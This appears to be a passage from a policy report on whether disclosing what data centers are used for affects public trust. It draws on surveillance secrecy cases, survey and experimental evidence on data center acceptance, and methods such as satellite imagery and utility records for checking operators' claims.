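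Who makes the disclosure may affect whom people blame. In Mountain View the city uncovered the problem, and its mayor presented the cancellation as holding a supplier to account. In Pflugerville a resident uncovered it and contradicted the city. Mountain View's residents could reasonably trust their officials more than Pflugerville's residents trust theirs, but nobody seems to have asked them.

### Phone trackers and the FBI's secrecy contracts

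Police secrecy about phone trackers went further because it kept information from judges. A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after one model, imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers, so police can locate a suspect's phone, but they also collect data from the other phones nearby. The FBI made local police sign nondisclosure agreements before they could buy the devices.

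The New York Civil Liberties Union sued for records from the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, and won in 2015. The county's 2012 agreement required the sheriff to seek the dismissal of a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about its surveillance device. The records also showed that the office had used the device 47 times and obtained a court order only once.

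In a Baltimore robbery case in 2014, a detective refused to explain how police had found a phone, citing an agreement with the FBI. The judge answered that the detective had no such agreement with the court and threatened to hold him in contempt. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence instead of letting him answer. The following April another Baltimore detective testified that the department had used phone-tracking devices about 4,300 times since 2007, and defense lawyers began reviewing old cases.

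The FBI wanted secrecy because criminals could evade the trackers if they knew how they worked. That justified hiding technical details, but not the fact that police were using the devices. The FBI said in 2015 that the agreements did not prevent police from disclosing that fact, although Erie County's agreement was written much more broadly. Once judges knew about the devices, they could decide whether using them was legal. A Maryland appeals court ruled in 2016 that police generally needed a warrant, and the US Justice Department had adopted a similar rule for federal agents in 2015.

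The FBI's agreements resemble the NDAs that data center developers ask local officials to sign, because both let an outside party limit what officials may tell the public. The phone tracker agreements had more serious consequences, since a person could go to prison without his lawyer knowing how the police had found him.

### The Utah Data Center before and after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began building a data center costing about $1.5 billion near Bluffdale, Utah, in 2011. Officials described its purpose in general terms, such as supporting cybersecurity. In March 2012 the journalist James Bamford argued in Wired that the center would store huge quantities of intercepted communications, including those of Americans. When asked about the center that July, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency did not hold data on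 US citizens. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

Both statements were false. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, including the numbers they called and the length of each call, but not what they said. People who had suspected the agency of mass surveillance were right, but the leaks did not establish exactly what the Utah building stored, and the government has kept that secret. People had better grounds for distrusting the agency's statements about the center than for believing any particular theory about the building.

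Public support for the government's surveillance fell as more details came out. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans approved of the collection of phone and internet data as part of antiterrorism efforts in July 2013, and 40% did in January 2014. The first poll came after the first leaks, so support may have already fallen by then. The polls also measured support for a policy rather than trust in the agency. In 2015 Congress ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.

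Secrecy about the Utah center extended to facts most towns would consider routine, such as water use. When The Salt Lake Tribune asked Bluffdale for the figures, the city withheld them at the NSA's request. An NSA official argued that outsiders could use them to estimate the center's computing power and then how much intelligence the agency was collecting. In 2014, Utah's records committee ordered the city to release the figures.

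The NSA had some reason to withhold its cooling water use, which gives a rough idea of how much computing a building does. But water use does not reveal whose communications the building stores, which was the public's main worry. The agency had already misled people about what its computing was used for. An agency that has done this will struggle to rebut even false theories about surveillance centers, since people have reason to doubt its denials.

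### Laws that require disclosure before purchase

In January 2020, San Diego city staff proposed a policy for the streetlights alone, but a City Council committee rejected it in favor of a broader framework for surveillance technology, according to the City of San Diego. The full council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. New York City had passed its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020. The two laws give the public different amounts of power.

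| | San Diego's TRUST Ordinance | New York's POST Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the police must publish | An impact report and a use policy | A combined impact and use policy |
| How the public can respond | Community meetings | Written comments |
| Outside advice | A privacy board reviews the proposal | None required |
| Who can refuse | The City Council | Nobody outside the police department |
| Checks afterward | An annual report on use | Audits by the police department's inspector general |

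New York's law shows the limits of disclosure without a right to refuse. In the first audit, in 2022, the inspector general found that the police had published policies, but many were written in general language and some grouped several technologies together, which could shield individual technologies from scrutiny. A resident could read such a policy without learning what a particular device does or who receives its data.

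San Diego gave its council a veto, but weakened the law before it had fully taken effect. In August 2023 the city extended the deadline for reviewing existing equipment from one year to four, according to the City of San Diego. In 2024 the council exempted tools such as databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Some of these reviews may have been a poor use of time, but the exemptions covered some of the equipment people were most likely to worry about.

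Also in August 2023, the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras and license plate readers, although its privacy board had advised against them. Supporters argued that the city had followed the new rules, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). Councilmember Vivian Moreno voted against the plate readers because she feared immigration authorities could get the data. This time the police use was in the proposal, and residents could object before the vote.

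Three years later, on November 16, 2026, the council voted 7–0 to end the program. Several council members had changed their positions, according to Hindmon and Rusch's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (2026). San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off its plate readers, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (PANA, 2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras.

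After the approval, and days before the vote, a local journalist reported that police investigating an officer suspected of a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim had used Flock to track both of them. Some people thought this clearly violated the city's policy (McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*). Residents also worried about the federal immigration crackdown, which had intensified since the council's 2023 vote.

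The San Diego ordinance therefore did not produce lasting acceptance, but it did change what people argued about. In 2020 they were angry that nobody had told them the police were using the cameras, while in 2026 they argued mainly about whether the police and Flock could be trusted with a system whose purpose was publicly known. Nobody seems to have run a survey experiment on whether such laws raise trust, so the ordinance may also have raised residents' trust while national news lowered it by more.

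### What Microsoft could not see

Flock has logs because it runs the search system. A cloud company rents computing to customers who run their own software, and it usually promises not to look at what they store. Microsoft's dispute over Israeli surveillance shows how that promise limits what even a very large operator knows about what its customers do.

Employees and members of the public had been asking whether the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that it was, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

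On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian had investigated with two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, the company opened a new review with an outside law firm.

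On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that investigators had never looked at the ministry's content and had used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages. He thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

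Those records could show how much storage a customer rented, in which country, and which AI services it paid for. They could not directly show whether the files contained intercepted phone calls or something else that can take up just as much space, such as medical scans. Microsoft could probably have found out more by opening the files, but a hospital or a newspaper needs to know that its cloud company will not do that whenever someone makes an accusation. The same privacy promise also shields spy agencies from scrutiny.

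Microsoft's May statement was therefore weaker than it sounded. "We found no evidence" of misuse may have been true, but the company had agreed not to examine the customer's files on Microsoft's own cloud, where the best evidence would be. The statement mentioned the review's limits only near the end, and did not explain that those files had not been examined. People who took it as proof that there had been no misuse had reason to feel misled in September, even if Microsoft had been honest both times.

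Cutting off the services may also have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, said the unit had already moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. The EFF, a digital rights group, said it had also asked Amazon for information and that Amazon had not even acknowledged the request.

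No survey seems to have measured whether Microsoft's admission raised or lowered trust in the company. The admission gave critics a confirmed example of misuse, but it also showed that Microsoft would act against a powerful customer when outsiders produced evidence. Amazon, which said nothing, avoided both effects.

A landlord that rents a data center to Microsoft knows even less, since it has no contract with Microsoft's customers and no billing records for them. It can publish any restrictions in the lease, but it cannot honestly promise that nobody uses the building for surveillance.

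## Does telling people what a data center is for change whether they accept it?

Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans about data centers with different purposes, and people seem to prefer one for online banking to one that trains AI. No study appears to have told people what a data center actually runs, or who its customers are, and measured the effect on their trust.

### Asking people to predict their own reaction

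The most direct question comes from a March 2026 survey by the research firm Escalent and the marketing agency Hahn. They asked 3,417 people, in 13 states where companies are building many data centers, whether learning that a local data center supported AI would make them more or less supportive of having one nearby. According to Escalent's *Data Centers Have an AI Problem* (2026), 26% said more supportive, 25% said less, and 43% said it would make no difference.

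The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so a town's average support might barely move even if half its residents changed their minds. In the same survey, 58% called US competitiveness in AI extremely or very important. At least 32% of respondents therefore considered it that important but would not view a local data center more favorably on hearing that it supported AI.

These figures are predictions, and people often predict their own reactions badly. Someone who dislikes AI may answer "less supportive" to express that dislike, even if they already opposed the data center. Many people already assume that a new data center is for AI, so they learn nothing new from the question. A better test would be to tell a random half of the sample that the data center supports AI, then ask everyone the same question about support. The difference in support between the two halves would measure the effect.

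The phrase "supported AI" is also vague. It could mean training or inference, for a cancer laboratory or a police department. People who said that supporting AI made no difference might have answered differently if they had known what the data center would do and for whom.

### Banking, government records and AI training

The polling company Public First compared several uses for data centers in an August 2026 online survey of 2,007 adults. It ran the survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants the country to build more data centers. The table shows the results from ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

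| Should America build more of these? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centers for storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

ITIF wrongly describes the 42% as a majority, but the gap in support between data centers for banking and those for AI training is large enough to matter. Among people who planned to vote Democratic, support for banking data centers exceeded opposition by 14 points, while opposition to AI training data centers exceeded support by 12 points. Republicans still supported data centers for AI training by 46% to 24%, compared with 54% to 19% for banking.

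The poll has two important limits. Respondents rated building data centers in America, not nearby, and only 26% of them supported a new one in their own community. ITIF also does not mention randomly assigning respondents to different uses. If everyone rated every use, seeing banking and AI side by side may have exaggerated the difference between their ratings.

The word "AI" may also affect what people assume about the building. Andy Masley, a blogger who thinks many environmental claims against data centers are wrong, points out that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones. He suggests that people may dislike AI, or may correctly assume that AI data centers are far larger. Polls about offices offer some evidence on this, since an office uses much less water and power than a data center. An ordinary office complex scored 35% to 25% when Public First asked about people's own communities,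 and an AI laboratory's offices scored 34% to 29% nationally in ITIF's poll. The questions differ, but the AI label seems to have made only a few points' difference for the offices. Some of the larger gap between types of data center may therefore come from how much water and power people think AI data centers use.

Everyday uses are also popular with voters, but they are less persuasive than other arguments for data centers. The Rainey Center, a policy group that favors building data centers, found in May 2026 that 60% of voters supported building them to keep email storage free, and that support dropped when the purpose was AI (Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026)). The wording "Ensure e-mail storage remains free" probably helped, because it describes a benefit as well as a use. In July the center tested nine arguments for data centers by having voters choose between two at a time. According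 to Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026), the everyday-uses argument won only 34% of its pairings, the worst result of the nine, while jobs won 65%.

A frontier developer could not honestly use the everyday argument anyway. An operator with a mix of tenants could truthfully mention email, but if most of its chips trained AI models, that would mislead residents, much as hearing mainly about brain tumors misled people in Ypsilanti Township.

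Half of the respondents in POLITICO's January 2026 poll supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the pollsters asked about a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country, support fell from 49% to 28% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris and from 36% to 15% among voters undecided about the midterm elections, Plautz and Marshall reported. Because that question added both a purpose and Trump's name, the poll can't show how much of the drop came from the purpose.

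Because the question added "Trump" and "AI" together, it is impossible to tell how much each lowered support. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thought both labels had negative political associations, but that Trump's name put these voters off especially strongly. He may well be right, since the drop among Harris voters was larger than the gap between banking and AI that Public First later found among Democrats. To separate the two effects, pollsters would need to test four versions of the question, with neither label, "Trump" alone, "AI" alone, and both.

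### What the randomized experiments varied

*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports an experiment that researchers at the California Institute of Technology ran in December 2025 with 2,247 registered voters. They wanted to test whether people fear data centers' use of water and power because they have nothing to compare it with. Everyone read about a Microsoft data center in Iowa that used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 while training an AI model, along with an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third read only these figures. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven golf courses for a month. The rest also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes, or a new aluminum smelter, for a month.

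More than 60% opposed a very large data center in their area, about a quarter were unsure, and the comparisons made little difference. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a little context won't calm people, because seven golf courses may sound modest while 100,000 homes may sound alarming. The experiment also cannot show whether the data center's purpose affected anyone, since every group read that it trained AI. For comparison, a fourth group could have read the same figures about a data center that stored medical records.

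In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) studied public support for data centers in Germany in two ways. First, they reminded some people of digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing, before asking about data centers. The reminder raised support only marginally. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judged hypothetical data centers with randomly varied characteristics, to estimate how much each characteristic mattered.

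Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect of the operator's nationality was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. The other characteristics in the researchers' summary concern decarbonization and the local environment and economy, not what the computing is for.

The German result shows that telling people who runs a data center can change their opinion much more than a general argument does. It also suggests that an American company might lose support by naming itself to a German town. Americans might react differently. Masley cites polls in which most of the largest technology companies are popular, including one in which only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google. That poll appears to date from 2021, though he says a more recent one gave similar results. Nobody seems to have tested whether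 naming Google as the tenant makes an American town more willing to accept a data center.

*Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (Yang and Woo, 2026) also looks at factors other than what a data center is for. Yang and Woo designed a survey of about 1,000 people to estimate how much compensation residents would want, and whether benefits such as district heating from waste heat or a public library would make them more accepting. They also asked about electromagnetic fields, which people had worried about with phone masts.

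### Do people judge the building or the industry?

Whether disclosing a data center's purpose could matter depends partly on what people are judging when they oppose it. The University of Virginia researchers concluded from their survey experiment that people judge the whole AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a November 2025 survey for Harvard, found instead that Americans judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby", and that the expected effect on quality of life mattered more than any other factor (Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*). If he is right, a company should talk about noise and traffic, though what the data center is used for could matter too if the Virginia researchers are right.

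Virginia's data support both views. In June 2026, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults about a local data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology", and 65% were opposed. Everyone was told the same purpose, so the survey can't show whether stating it changed their answers. In their own words, opponents mostly cited water, resources and the environment. But when the researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had affected their judgment. The list may have led people to agree with reasons that mattered little to them, or it may have reminded them of reasons they had left out.

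The same survey asked people who did not support the data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The amounts mean little because nobody had to act on these answers. Still, they suggest that most of these respondents thought a company could compensate them for their objection, though a sizable minority did not.

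Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) also reports mixed findings. When people chose between hypothetical data centers, water use mattered most, followed by permanent jobs. But people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers than others were. They also tended to oppose other kinds of development, but the gap between them and others was far wider for data centers.

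Masley argues that the backlash is about the buildings rather than AI. At least three-quarters of the opponents Gallup questioned did not mention AI. Americans' worries about AI have also changed little since ChatGPT appeared, while opposition to data centers has soared, a contrast the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found in 2026. A steady dislike of AI cannot by itself explain a sudden rise in opposition, but it could help explain it if people who had long disliked AI only recently learned that data centers run it. Masley admits that his conclusion is convenient for him, because he spends much of his time correcting claims about water and power.

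### Can facts about water and power persuade people?

Technology executives have been arguing online about whether the backlash against data centers is a communications problem or something deeper. In August 2026 Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, posted that the industry needed "a new narrative", according to Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026). The most encouraging evidence for that approach is a Rainey Center poll of 1,010 registered voters in May. The center announced that support swung "by a net +31 points" after voters read that modern data centers recycle water as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years.

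The poll asked whether knowing this information changed people's view of data centers. Some 37% said they were more supportive, 6% said they were less supportive, and the remaining 57% reported no change or were unsure. The center subtracted the 6% from the 37%, but the resulting 31 points do not measure a swing in support. A person who moved from strong opposition to slightly weaker opposition could count as "more supportive", and so could someone who had always supported data centers and liked the new argument.

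Masley first cited the result as a 31-point jump in support and as evidence that worries about water were driving the backlash. A reader then explained how the center had calculated the figure, and Masley withdrew the point. The reader also suspected that people were giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted, and noted that very different arguments produced similar numbers.

The results for the other arguments support that suspicion. For each of the eight arguments for data centers in the May poll, more voters than not said it moved them, and the net scores ranged only from 24 to 37. Even the claim that AI could fight inflation scored 33. Scores this similar may reflect politeness more than persuasion. Making voters choose between arguments, as the center did in July, is better because they cannot agree with everything, but it shows only which argument people like more.

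One statement in the May poll, that new data centers "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid", was also factually doubtful. Some do, but Clark and Halsey describe getting connected to the grid as the main bottleneck for large operators. A company that repeated the statement in a town where its data center used the grid would soon lose whatever support it had gained.

A controlled experiment would probably find a much smaller effect. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments on political persuasion. Information tended to move people's views slightly in the direction it supported, with effects that were similar across groups and lasted. If facts about water have similar effects, a truthful explanation would be worth giving but would win over a few people in a hundred rather than 31.

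Even removing a data center's effects on water and electricity bills may not be enough to win people over. The think tank Third Way asked Americans about building data centers in their state "the right way", with no water use and no electricity costs passed on to other customers. They split almost evenly, with 43% in favor and 41% against (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026, *What's in It for Me?*). Some opponents may have had other objections, such as noise or AI, and others may not have believed that a company could keep such a promise.

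Bad news about costs may have larger effects. In POLITICO's poll, 48% of people who had been open to a local data center said they would oppose it if their energy bills rose by $25 a month. They too were predicting their reaction, but a company that disclosed such an increase could expect to lose many supporters.

### Promises about rules

Two polls have found much more support for data centers that come with conditions. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that with no AI-specific rules, 57% would keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it.

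The institute ran the poll itself, and the question's wording favored its preferred policy. A data center "with no AI-specific rules" sounds more worrying than one described without any mention of rules, so some of the 19-point drop may come from removing that phrase and not from adding guardrails. A third version of the question that didn't mention rules would show how much. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with 47% overall. Those figures probably come from a question in which people chose between a data center with guardrails and one without, and 74% chose guardrails.

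Still, safety rules for AI do nothing about water or noise, so if the fall in opposition in the poll is real, some people who oppose a local data center are worried about what runs in it. Respondents would then be reacting to control over the workload rather than knowledge of it, since they weren't told which models the data center would train or for whom.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, commissioned a poll of 2,202 registered voters in July. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 58% would let a proposed data center go ahead, and 24% would stop it, if it had to disclose its electricity use, pay for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Disclosure was only one of the three conditions, and voters worried about their bills may have agreed because of the payments alone. Respondents also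 had to assume that the company would meet the conditions, which many residents doubt.

### Who is believed about data centers

Only 15% of Escalent's respondents considered data center companies a credible source of information about data centers, the same share as for federal agencies. Local electric utilities scored 24%, and independent energy experts and environmental and community organizations scored 30% each. Escalent concluded that utilities should speak up, but it advises utilities, so this interpretation suits its clients. Because even independent experts scored only 30%, hiring one would not immediately solve a company's credibility problem.

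Other polls also found that companies make poor messengers, but they differed on who makes good ones. The Rainey Center found that family members, farmers and landowners, and small business owners each had a net credibility of about 25 points, while every institution was weak. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) found that governors and renewable energy companies had an advantage over both parties in Washington. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and polls can only measure trust in the messengers they list.

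Third Way's online focus group of 100 swing voters, held on June 2, 2026, illustrates the distrust. Participants watched footage of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Congress about the benefits of AI and data centers. Most found him unpersuasive, and one said, "He's the CEO of Chat, he's selling his own medicine." They also watched Kevin O'Leary promise thousands of jobs in Utah, and overwhelmingly sided with the interviewer who challenged him. The researchers, Sagatelova and Becker, conclude that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. A group of 100 people cannot establish that, and a session built around two rich men promoting their own projects was likely to bring out distrust of companies. The researchers warn against applying the findings to the whole population.

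These ratings do not show what would happen if a company published its list of tenants, because people may still learn from a source they distrust. They do suggest that disclosures about use are especially hard to make credible. An independent energy expert can check a data center's electricity and water figures but cannot see its workload, while the developer that runs the software knows the most about that workload and is among the least believed sources.

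In a survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, 92% wanted a better explanation of why the country needs new data centers (*Despite criticism of energy consumption, a majority is open*). That is a good reason to provide one, but people could still reject a data center after hearing it.

### An experiment on workloads and end uses

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, notes that research on public opinion about data centers is still limited. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied what people learn about a data center's workloads or end uses. Commercial research has focused on what companies could say to promote themselves. Milltown Partners, for example, tested industry messages and pledges on 6,872 American voters, according to StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026).

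A suitable experiment would describe one hypothetical data center to everyone, with the same size, water use, electricity use and number of jobs. Fixing those facts would stop people from guessing that an AI data center is larger. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five versions of the description.

| Version | What people read about the data center's use |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
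| Refusal | The operator declines to name its tenants or their work |
| Workload | Half of the computing trains AI models and half answers users' requests |
| Medical use | The workload description, plus a list of customers that do medical research |
| Medical and police use | The same list, plus a police agency that searches recorded video |

Before and after reading, everyone would say whether they trust the operator, whether they would accept the data center nearby, and whether they suspect it has a secret harmful purpose. The refusal version would show whether openly declining to answer is worse than saying nothing, which the experiments with redacted documents could not test. The police version would show whether an unwelcome fact lowers acceptance while raising trust, as disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks did. Medical research is a sensible choice for the favorable use because it was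 the only one of 13 areas Annenberg asked about where more Americans expected AI to help than to harm.

Half of each group could read that the operator had made the statement, and the other half that an independent auditor had checked it. This would test the effect of credibility without asking people whom they believe.

The experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of the five groups, or 7,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 35%. McDonald and Hanmer (2023) note in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* that designs comparing different people lose statistical power. Asking the same people before and after they learn what the data center is for helps, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the later one. If the correlation between the two answers were about 0.7, around half as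 many participants would be enough. The University of Virginia used a before-and-after design with four randomized groups to compare kinds of community investment, and could adapt it to compare end uses.

Researchers could tell some participants at the start that tenants might change, then tell all of them a month later that the data center's main tenant had changed. If the warning protected trust, operators would have a good reason to include one, even though it would make the original disclosure sound less certain.

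An online experiment would still involve an imaginary data center. A company with 20 similar sites could test disclosure at real ones by publishing the tenants and broad end uses of ten, chosen at random, and those of the other ten six months later. Independent researchers would survey residents near all 20 before and after the first disclosures. News from one town could reach the others and blur the comparison, and 20 sites might be too few to reveal a small effect. The company would also have to commit to publishing the results before it knew how residents had reacted.

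## What could a frontier developer disclose, and how could outsiders check it?

In an experiment, researchers can tell people that an independent auditor has checked an operator's statement, but a real developer would have to find someone able to check it. That is fairly easy for a campus's electricity use but much harder for the share of computing that serves the military, where outsiders have little evidence beyond what the company tells them.

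### What makes a disclosure credible

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if it is free to make and nobody can check it. An honest developer and a dishonest one can both announce that a data center will do medical research, so residents learn little from the announcement. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar things, but it carries less as their interests diverge. A developer seeking a permit and a resident worried about surveillance may want very different things.

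In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It published no figures on how much the team used. In May 2024, as OpenAI was dissolving the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with its work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. With four years to keep its promise, OpenAI could have told critics at almost any point that it still had time.

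The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, help explain why publishing more is not enough. She distinguished transparency, which makes information available, from trustworthiness, which means being honest, competent and reliable. She argued that transparency can end secrecy without ending deception, and that people who must publish everything may write more evasively. She thought institutions should try to deserve trust and help people judge whether they do. By that standard, the search logs from Pflugerville's license plate readers were useful even though they damaged trust, because that trust rested on a false assurance. A 300-page file of chip statistics might fail the same standard even if every number were correct, since few residents could use it to judge whether the developer deserved trust.

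Penalties for lying give companies a reason to be careful. Investors can sue over a misleading share prospectus, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break published promises to consumers. A company can also make a promise more believable by keeping it when doing so harms its business. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal is better evidence than Anthropic's written policy that the company meant those limits, although it doesn't show whether every customer has obeyed them.

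Penalties deter lies only if someone can discover the lies. That takes either a check by a person or instrument outside the company's control, or a record that others can inspect. A record has the advantage that people can use it to disprove a claim months later, when they have thought of new questions.

### The facts a developer could publish

The table lists facts that a developer or its landlord could put in a regular public statement.

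| Disclosure | Who holds the fact | What developers publish now | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and tenant | Owner, operator and tenant | Announcements about some large sites; many leases stay secret | Deeds, permits and suppliers' securities filings |
| Power and water | Operator and utilities | Mostly companywide totals; Google lists water use by site | Utility records, permits and satellite images |
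| Shares of computing for training, experiments, inference and internal use | Developer | No regular breakdown | An inspector samples job records; power measurements can test some claims about training |
| Share for safety research | Developer | Occasional pledges | An inspector applies a published definition to job records |
| Government and military customers, by category | Developer, and cloud companies that resell its models | Announcements of selected contracts | Public spending records; a cleared inspector for classified work |
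| Forbidden uses | Developer | Usage policies, and reports on some banned accounts | Comparing the policy with contracts and enforcement records |
| Notice of a change of use | Tenant and operator | No routine notice | Comparing successive statements, leases and permits |

A developer that discloses what share of its computing goes to each use should say whether it is counting hours of chip time, money spent or calculations performed, since these would give different shares for the same year. It should also report internal use separately, because much of it is inference done for research.

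Safety research is even harder to define. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but customers also expect models to do this, so a developer could count the work as either safety research or ordinary product development. Without a published definition, the company could report a much larger share of computing for safety without changing how it uses its chips.

The developer also has to choose whether to report figures for each campus or for the whole company. Because Anthropic moves work among its suppliers, one campus's shares might change from week to week. Companywide shares would be steadier, but neighbors would learn less about their local campus.

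Campaigners have mostly asked for facts about the data center itself. AI Now Institute's *Transparency* recommends that local governments require the names of the developer, shell companies, operator and financers, and figures for water, energy, noise, tax breaks and jobs. It treats the "end user" as a separate problem. Amazon's cloud division, for example, sells computing to the software company Palantir, which has worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2011. The institute wants lawmakers to ban harmful uses of AI directly, alongside any rules for data centers. That is sensible, because a data center permit is poorly suited to regulating what a customer's customer does.

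Some applicants cannot name a tenant because they do not have one yet. The AI Now Institute thinks cities should reject any applicant who cannot account for the project's expected resource use. In Mooresville, North Carolina, commissioners refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group checks the size of data centers without help from the companies. The group learns of sites from news reports, permits and company statements, then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

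AI data centers have cooling units with large fans outside, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby, a combination that warehouses rarely have. The researchers count the cooling units and measure the fans, then use a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw.

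The group then compares the estimate with other evidence. Air quality permits often state the number and capacity of backup generators, because diesel engines pollute. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the fan-based estimate was 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

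The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for the building's size, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Further analysis suggests that its estimates of computing power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its list included 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

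Satellite images reveal very little about who uses a building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". Outsiders' analyses can also be hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies but does not publish it.

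### Utility records

Electric and water utilities meter what they sell, so they have better information than any satellite can provide. Anyone with the right to see the readings could check a developer's consumption figures against them at almost no cost.

Often nobody outside the company checks a data center's resource use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) draws on interviews with officials, utility staff and community advocates in several states. The most consistent complaint from water utilities and environmental advocates was that no standard reporting for individual facilities lets them compare a site's use with what the company promised at permitting. The AI Now Institute wants monthly public reports on each data center's water and electricity use, and wants states to specify that companies cannot withhold these figures as trade secrets.

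A dispute in The Dalles, Oregon, shows why that might matter. When The Oregonian asked how much water Google's data centers used, the city sued to keep the figure secret, and Google paid its legal costs. (The AI Now Institute says Google itself sued.) The city gave up in 2022 and released records showing that Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Google now publishes its water use by site, so the figure was evidently not too sensitive to release.

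### Audited accounts and share prospectuses

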